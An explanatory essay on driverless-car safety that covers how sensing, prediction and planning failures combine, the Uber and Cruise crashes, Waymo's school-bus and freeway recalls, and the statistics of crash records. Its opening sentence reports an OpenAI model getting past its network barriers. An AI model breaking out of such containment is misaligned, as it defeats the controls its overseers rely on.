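When OpenAI's model got past its network barriers in September, faster detection could have saved at most 15 minutes, because most of the delay came after the alert. Delays after detection are also a problem for driverless cars, on a scale of seconds. Their sensors have improved a great deal, but the cars have become safer to the same degree only if poor sensing was causing most of the failures and the rest of the car makes good use of what the sensors detect.

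### From the sensors to the remote staff

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a school bus that has stopped across the road to pick up children. The car's cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, detect a large object. The software then has four jobs:

1. classify the object as a school bus with its red lights flashing
2. predict what the bus and any children nearby will do
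3. plan to stop and wait
4. control the brakes so that the car follows the plan

If the software is unsure, it can send a question to a person in a remote office.

A mistake at one step can lead to unsafe driving, but it doesn't always. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of a neural network that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but if the network confuses it with a different sign that also means stop, the car still stops and nobody is in danger. The car can also do the wrong thing even when the software labels everything correctly.

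Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, also point out that developers usually train these networks to reduce their average error, with every example counting equally. Training then penalizes missing a pedestrian five metres ahead no more than missing one on the far side of a car park. Sensing could become ten times more accurate on average but improve much less in the situations where mistakes injure people.

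### What a tenfold improvement is worth

Suppose sensing causes a share s of a car's failures and becomes k times better, while everything else stays the same. The share of failures that remains is

(1 − s) + s/k.

Cutting sensing failures to a tenth reduces a system's total failures by 36% if sensing causes 40% of them, and by about 86% if it causes 95%.

| Share caused by sensing | Total fall, sensing 10 times better | Total fall, sensing 100 times better | Total fall, perfect sensing |
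|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 39.6% | 40% |
| 70% | 63% | 69.3% | 70% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 94.1% | 95% |

In the top row, the second tenfold improvement in sensing hardly reduces failures. After the first one, sensing causes only four of every 64 remaining failures, and the other 60 have causes that no sensor can fix. As sensors get better, each further improvement should help less.

Automatic emergency braking is the best evidence that better sensing can make the whole system safer. It uses a camera or radar to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police crash reports for cars with and without it. Cars that had both automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front about half as often. A 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers and the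 US government found a 49% reduction overall. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for model years 2021 to 2023.

The reduction is large because the technology addresses the main cause of these crashes, which is drivers noticing the car in front too late. The driver still does everything else. The studies also tested detection and braking together, so they don't show what better detection would achieve if the car responded badly. For pedestrians, the institute found 27% fewer crashes overall but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, where better sensing probably would help.

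Fast detection can also reduce the harm a driverless car does in a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17. But a car's sensors can't see through an SUV, and any decision to drive slower outside a school would have to come from its planner.

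### Two crashes after detection

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected the pedestrian it killed 5.6 seconds before it hit her. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, reconstructed the car's decisions from its data. This is a shortened version of the timeline in the NTSB's final report:

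| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
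| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where the woman had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

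Based on the speeds in the timeline, she was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. Uber limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, and within those limits it needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 50 metres from her when it first classified her as a bicycle. A correct prediction even then would have let it stop in time, so sensors with a longer range would have made no difference.

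The car recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then waited a second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Even without the delay, braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed would only have cut that to about 35 mph.

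The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to it. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they were paying attention. The Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding pedestrians was designed to switch off during Uber's tests.

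This crash shows why the share of failures caused by sensing is hard to measure. Stable classification, a better prediction or an attentive operator could each have prevented it, so an analyst could reasonably list it under several causes. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, and improving one part could prevent some crashes blamed on another.

Uber's own analysis supports that more hopeful reading. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, since the car had detected her earlier than that. But Uber's engineers had already studied this crash, which makes it an easier test for the new software than a situation nobody has thought of.

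A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 supports both sides. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath. In its recall report, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

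The car made the woman's injuries worse by pulling over, which is usually sensible after a minor collision. Better sensing might have prevented this. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not classify or track her. A rule that kept the car still after any contact with a person until somebody had checked underneath could also have prevented the further injuries.

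### Two sensing systems and a shared mistake

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has the best argument that better sensing can make the whole car safe. It builds two separate sensing systems, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is the product of each system's chance of missing it. For example, if each system misses one critical object in 10,000, both will miss only one in 100 million.

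The same reasoning makes testing much easier. To be 95% sure that a failure rate is below one in 100 million, a developer needs about 300 million cases without a failure. Showing that each system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes only about 30,000 cases per system. Mobileye gives this as one of its reasons for keeping the two systems separate.

Mobileye's planner follows formal rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that keep the car far enough from other road users to cope with the worst they might do within stated assumptions. Mobileye claims that a car following these rules will never cause an accident. If that is right, sensing errors cause almost all the remaining crashes for which the car is responsible, so s is close to 100% and better sensing makes the car proportionally safer.

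The rules are only as good as their assumptions, however, and Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable. Its example is a narrow residential street lined with parked cars, where the safest car would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. Keeping safe distances also doesn't satisfy every legal requirement, since a car could stay well away from every child and still illegally pass a stopped school bus.

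The sensing argument has a more serious weakness, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. One event or flaw defeats both systems together. If a fraction β of each system's failures has such a shared cause and p is each system's failure rate, the joint failure rate is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

When p is one in 10,000 and β is 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 100 million. A 1% overlap therefore makes joint failures about a hundred times as common as they would be if the two systems failed independently. The overlap also reduces the benefit of further progress. If both systems become ten times better but still share 1% of their failures, joint failures become only about ten times rarer, whereas independent systems would make them a hundred times rarer.

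The short tests can't reveal this. A developer who runs both systems on the same 30,000 cases would expect 0.03 joint failures if the true rate is one in a million and 0.0003 if it is one in 100 million. Either way, the developer will almost certainly see none.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases.

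Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Redundancy still helped. If three of the programs vote and the majority wins, the result is wrong about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. Based on their individual failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have greatly overestimated how much safer they made the system.

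Cameras and lidar probably share fewer mistakes than programs written from one specification, because they work on different physical principles. Mud on a camera lens doesn't affect a lidar unit on the roof. But developers may leave the same things out of the training data for both systems. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which were missing from many training datasets because nobody had foreseen them. Heavy rain, a faulty computer or a wrong map could also affect both systems.

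Two systems can also disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but responds to the false alarms of both. If each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, the car will brake needlessly about twice in 1,000. Uber added its one-second delay because of false alarms, so the additional ones from an extra sensor can put pressure on developers to weaken the car's response.

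### The school buses in Austin

In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, although their sensors were working. Waymo explained the original fault in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to the filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

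Waymo presumably expected the new prediction method to be better overall, but combined with an old rule that had seemed harmless, it made the car more dangerous near school buses. The arithmetic of shares works only if everything else stays the same when one part improves, which was not the case here. Changing a component can create a new kind of failure as well as remove old ones.

Waymo traced the first known case of illegal school bus passing to 22 September 2025 and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said the change made the cars better than human drivers in such situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo had told it about the updates. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official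 asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during student pickup and drop-off times, as the district had requested after documenting 19 violations. Shepardson reports that Waymo refused to stop.

Waymo filed the recall in December, but the violations continued. By late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

One of the later incidents involved a different part of the system, the remote staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street. Three other vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed,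 a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the Waymo drove past, and another car followed it.

The car had initially stopped, as it should have, but it drove on after the worker who was supposed to help gave it a wrong answer. More confident classification might have prevented this, because the car would have had no reason to ask. A planner that kept the car stopped whenever a stop arm was out, regardless of the worker's answer, would also have prevented it. The NTSB hasn't explained why the worker answered wrongly, so it is too early to blame a poor picture, time pressure or training.

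Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers are not a demanding standard. Yet in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, says he thinks Waymo's record was much worse than theirs, perhaps ten times worse by his rough estimate. He adds that Austin caught so many violations because its buses carry enforcement cameras, which makes comparisons with other cities difficult.

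It is still unclear whether Waymo has fixed the problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars significantly and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

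### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

A long-running dispute about self-driving cars is whether they need lidar, a sensor that measures distance directly and works in the dark. Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheap enough to put in every car it sells. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with their eyes, and that extra sensors can make a car less safe because the software has to choose which one to use when their readings conflict. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar.

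The Tempe crash offers some support for Musk's point about disagreement between sensors. Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and no longer had a speed for her. But Uber fixed this without removing a sensor, by changing how the software combined the readings and by keeping an object's history when its classification changed.

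The strongest argument against using cameras alone is that they can fail in poor visibility. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A second kind of sensor could plausibly prevent crashes like these, since glare that interferes with a camera does not necessarily affect radar or lidar.

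Comparing the two companies' services doesn't settle the dispute. Waymo is further along with driverless rides, but the companies also differ in their software, maps, remote staff and choice of streets, so nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from lidar.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show more clearly what extra sensors can and can't do. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in the car's response, since its sensors had detected the hazard. Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so the same day it narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The Austin schools had also asked Waymo to narrow the operating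 domain, but without success.

The freeway failures had mixed causes. In April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and entered construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the San Francisco incidents to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy therefore combined better recognition with new priorities, lower speeds and more help from remote staff.

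These cases also show a limit of Mobileye's multiplication. Two sensing systems can back each other up only when both can detect what matters. Lidar can detect a cone or a bus, but only a camera can read the words on an ordinary road sign or see the colour of a flashing light. For that information, a car with lidar still depends on its cameras and the software that interprets their images, so the relevant failure rate is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100 million.

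Lidar therefore seems worth having wherever a car might otherwise fail to notice a solid object, especially in the dark or in glare. It would have done little about the school buses or the flooded road. A handful of recalls isn't enough to estimate what share of Waymo's failures comes from sensing, since companies recall cars for recurring faults rather than for a random sample of mistakes. But they do show that a car with three kinds of sensor can still have dangerous faults in prediction and planning.

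Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late June. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will not consider letting the cars back until Waymo shows that they can both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

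## What a driving record shows about future safety

California barred Waymo from its freeways even though the company's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets. That record covers hardly any freeway driving, so the ban doesn't contradict it. A long driving record is good evidence about the kind of driving that produced it. Anyone who uses it to predict next year's safety also has to assume that the cars and roads will stay much the same, or will change in a known way.

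### How many miles are enough

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge because they are so rare. Suppose a fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile and this rate stays constant. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is e^(−λn). If the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers, that chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it has fallen to 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the fleet is safer than they are. For any confidence level C,

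e^(−λn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/λ.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing by the death rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

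The fleet must drive those 275 million miles without a death. If it has a fatal crash, it must drive further, until human drivers would have only a 5% chance of having so few fatal crashes over the same distance.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 1,556 million |

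City Journal, which supports allowing robotaxis in New York, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million driverless miles. With that many fatal crashes, Waymo would need 578 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That is more than twice the distance its driverless cars had covered by June 2026, and a third fatal crash would increase the number of miles needed.

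In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Phil Koopman says the cars will have to go a billion miles before anyone knows how fatalities turn out. He doesn't give a calculation, but the table suggests the figure is reasonable. A fleet with half the human death rate would have about five fatal crashes in 964 million miles, just few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet only 20% safer would need about five billion miles to show the same.

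Koopman has also called Kalra and Paddock's paper dated. Ladkin (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, that he saw nothing dated in the questions or the arithmetic, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years earlier. But he agreed that such calculations are of little use for judging how safe the cars are. They mainly show how long it would take to find out by counting deaths.

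The formula also leaves out everything except the miles. Another engineer in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion objected that every car is developed with many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think that otherwise it equals the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96% sure. Engineers who were only 50% sure at the start should be 73% sure after the same miles. The same driving record therefore leaves engineers more confident if they already had a good safety case.

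### Waymo's record against two benchmarks

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

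Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury-crash figure, because the federal road-safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of such crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figure for serious crashes, though police probably miss fewer of those.

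The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked the record differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because they happened off public roads, a human was driving or there was no qualifying crash.

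They then read the descriptions of the other 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

| | Waymo's comparison | The institute's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
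| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Any crash a reasonable person would report to police |
| Human benchmark | Corrected for unreported crashes and weighted by district | Police reports for the whole urban area, uncorrected |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But they calculated it from much lower crash rates than Waymo did, 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. The similar reductions are reassuring because the two methods make different assumptions, even though they produce different estimates of how dangerous human drivers are.

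Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the institute's 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo's cars drive in dense districts while the institute's figure covers the whole urban area. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes, though only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

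IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This figure is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

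Part of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the institute's 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it has also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain little of their lower rate of injury claims. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

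Human benchmarks also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They are the right comparison for estimating what would happen if Waymos replaced typical drivers, but beating them doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a sober person who is paying attention. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

### Three crashes and a retracted report

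A dispute in New York in July 2026 showed how easily a comparison of rare crashes can go wrong. A research programme at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans, an advocacy group that worked on the report, said in its announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, that Waymo had about a third as many injury crashes per mile. But it put Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone at one and a half times that of New York's professional drivers.

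Waymo's rate came from three crashes in 220 million miles, and the professional drivers' rate from 16 in 1.75 billion. The report's 95% intervals overlapped, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the professionals. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been about the same as the professionals'.

One of the three crashes had little to do with Waymo's driving. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla came up behind the queue at 98 mph and hit another car, killing one of its occupants, and that car bumped the Waymo. Human benchmarks also include cars waiting at red lights, so it would be unfair to drop the crash from Waymo's count alone. But with only three crashes, this one accounts for a third of the rate.

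The larger problem was that the report defined serious injury differently for different groups of drivers. For Waymo and for New York drivers in general, the term covered injuries such as fractures. For professional drivers, it covered only injuries that were life-threatening or likely to cause lasting disability. City Journal reported that New York's drivers in general had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, while the professionals had almost exactly one. If the professionals had the same ratio as drivers in general, they would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs.

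The researchers withdrew the comparison after Waymo pointed out its flaws. They explained that the city's agencies had inconsistent data and definitions, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the revised version finds Waymo has 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's professional drivers and 87% fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. The 87% figure is almost the same as City Journal's estimate.

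Two of the original report's arguments still hold after the correction. A robotaxi mostly replaces a professional driver, so a city should compare it with professionals, as Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still recommends. Robotaxis may also drive further to carry passengers the same distance. The report estimated that Waymo drives 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts. This difference reduces Waymo's 62% advantage per mile to about 56% per passenger mile.

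A record from other cities also might not hold in New York. Waymo's own spokesman said the company couldn't be certain what its safety benefit there would be. An opinion piece in Streetsblog NYC (2026) goes further, arguing that safety in Atlanta and Phoenix is very little evidence of safety on Atlantic Avenue or the Queensboro Bridge. That is too strong, since other cities also have pedestrians and junctions.

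Waymo's count of two fatal crashes in 220 million miles is weaker evidence of its safety than its low rate of serious crashes might suggest. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable streets, which works out to about five in 220 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 14% of the time. City Journal says Waymo wasn't blamed for either crash, which is a better reason for optimism than the count.

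Waymo has also tried to estimate its effect on traffic deaths without waiting for deaths to occur. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven in each one. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation covers the kinds of crashes people have, but not fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

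### A lasting advantage or a growing one

After its driverless cars had covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo reported about 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. After about 270 million miles, the reduction is 82%. On these figures, the cars' advantage over human drivers has lasted but hasn't grown.

However, the early figure came from only three injury crashes, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 56% to 97%. The two percentages also don't measure quite the same thing, because Waymo has changed how it calculates them. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it began counting injuries of unknown severity, which tends to raise its own crash rate, and began adjusting the human benchmark for location. According to later notes (Waymo, 2025), it also switched from reporting Phoenix and San Francisco together to combining all its main cities by mileage.

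Waymo seems to have made more progress in reducing serious crashes. Harvey (2025), in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, reported 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers after 56 million miles. eWeek later published *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, and by June 2026 the reduction was 95%. Waymo's serious-crash rate had apparently fallen from 15% to 5% of the human rate.

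But an 85% reduction over 56 million miles corresponds to about two serious crashes, and the latest figure to about three in all. Even if the cars had not improved at all, at least two of the three crashes would fall in the first fifth of the miles about 11% of the time. Three crashes are therefore too few to establish the trend, though it may be real.

Teoh and colleagues interpret the record as showing that Waymo has maintained its level of safety. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, while earlier studies found 64% fewer for the Google project that became Waymo and 55% fewer for Waymo itself. Keeping this advantage while moving into new cities is an achievement, because the cars had to handle unfamiliar streets and driving habits. The record supports a forecast that Waymo will stay safer than human drivers in similar places, but gives little reason to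 expect the gap to keep widening.

Other drivers' behavior also limits how far better driving can reduce Waymo's crash rate. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of its roughly 182 injury crashes, and in the institute's smaller sample of two-car rear-end crashes, the other car hit the Waymo in 13 of 15 cases. If Waymo halved all its other injury crashes while rear-end collisions continued at the same rate, its total would fall by only about a quarter, and its reduction compared with human drivers would rise from 82% to 87%. Waymo can prevent some rear-end collisions by braking more predictably, but the rest depend on the drivers behind.

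### Models of reliability growth

Engineers have a standard way to estimate whether a machine is improving as its makers find and fix faults. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that when he plotted a machine's total failures per hour of use against total hours, with both on logarithmic scales, the points often fell on a straight line. For a car, with miles in place of hours, this means that the expected number of crashes after m miles is

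N(m) = a × m^b,

where a sets the starting level and b shows whether the car is improving. The crash rate falls if b is below 1, stays the same if b is 1 and rises if b is above 1. The current rate is b × N/m, so an improving car is always safer now than its average so far. Larry Crow, working for the US Army in the 1970s, treated the failures as random events, which lets engineers calculate how uncertain b is.

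The institute's data allow a rough example. Waymo's driverless cars had 17 police-reportable crashes in about 10 million miles by the end of 2023, and 64 in 50 million by the end of 2024. Crashes rose 3.8-fold while miles rose fivefold, so

b = ln(64/17) / ln(50/10) = 0.82.

The average rate over the 50 million miles was 1.28 crashes per million. The modeled rate at the end of 2024 was 0.82 × 1.28, or about 1.05. If the same improvement continued, the rate would fall to about 0.8 by 271 million miles.

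With only 64 crashes, b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.08. The forecast for 271 million miles then ranges from about 0.35 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, so the car could be improving rapidly or getting slightly worse.

Changes in the data can also distort the model's results. Applying the same formula to Waymo's own injury counts, 3 in 7.1 million miles and about 182 in 271.3 million, gives a b of 1.13, which would mean the cars are becoming more dangerous. The broader definition of an injury and the move into new cities are at least as likely to explain that result, and the count of three could easily have been five by chance.

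### Why rare faults slow the growth

Duane's line also depends on developers finding faults at a steady pace. If a car has one crash per million miles, all caused by a single fault, the developer will probably see that fault within a few million miles and can then eliminate the crashes by fixing it. But if the same crash rate comes from 1,000 different faults, each causing one crash per billion miles, fixing one fault lowers the rate by only 0.1%. After 271 million miles, the developer will have seen about 240 of the faults, and even if every repair works, the crash rate will have fallen by only 24%.

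*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, by Liu and Feng, describes a further difficulty for cars that learn from data. Developers train a neural network by showing it batches of examples and adjusting it after each batch. If only one example in a million contains a dangerous situation, almost every batch has none, so the network gets very little guidance on how to handle danger. Liu and Feng show that, under simplifying assumptions, the adjustments have at least a million times the variance they would have if the network trained on the dangerous examples alone. As the car becomes safer, dangerous situations become rarer and the problem gets worse.

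Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), Mobileye's chief technology officer and one of its founders, reach a similar conclusion in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. A driver often has several correct choices, such as staying in a lane or changing lanes, but the training data show only the one the driver made. Their mathematical model suggests that this variety in ordinary driving can make it harder to learn from rare events. In the model, a situation that is ten times rarer takes about 100 times as much data to learn.

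They also calculate that making a system's errors 100 times rarer could require 10²⁰ times as much data. That figure uses a rate of learning taken from language models, and Mobileye sells an alternative to the approach they criticise. Developers can also simulate rare events instead of waiting for them, or select the dangerous moments from a large fleet's recordings and train on those, as Liu and Feng recommend. The calculations are a good reason not to expect safety to rise in proportion to mileage, but they don't show that it must stop rising.

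### Roads, weather and software outside the record

Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it is a poor guide to how safe the cars will be there. In the areas the institute studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Freeway crashes involve higher speeds, and a car that handles junctions well may still fail to recognise a lane closure, as Waymo's did in November. Good results on city streets may make an official more willing to consider a freeway test, but the test is still needed.

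The record also doesn't show how the cars handle snow, because none of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets an appreciable amount. The human drivers in the benchmark didn't have to deal with it either. A car that has 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix might have fewer or more than human drivers in a Boston winter. Koopman makes a similar point about hurricanes, and The New Republic adds large network failures and rural areas with poor mobile coverage. More miles in the same conditions wouldn't show how the cars handle any of these.

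Software updates are a harder problem because they affect driving even on streets the record covers. Waymo pools the crashes from all its releases, so after an update the average still mostly describes older versions. A sudden fault can also leave that average unchanged, as it did when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, which doesn't count as a crash.

How soon Waymo could judge a single software release depends on the type of harm. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so by Kalra and Paddock's formula, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats that rate. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could reach that total within weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, more than Waymo's driverless cars had driven in total by June 2026, and developers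 will probably have replaced the software long before it drives that far.

Waymo accepts that it can't approve new software based on its driving record. It describes the crash data as a check after the fact and says it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready. The record is still useful for that decision, because if earlier releases performed on the road as predicted in their safety cases, there is more reason to trust the same process for the next one.

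### Operators that publish no mileage

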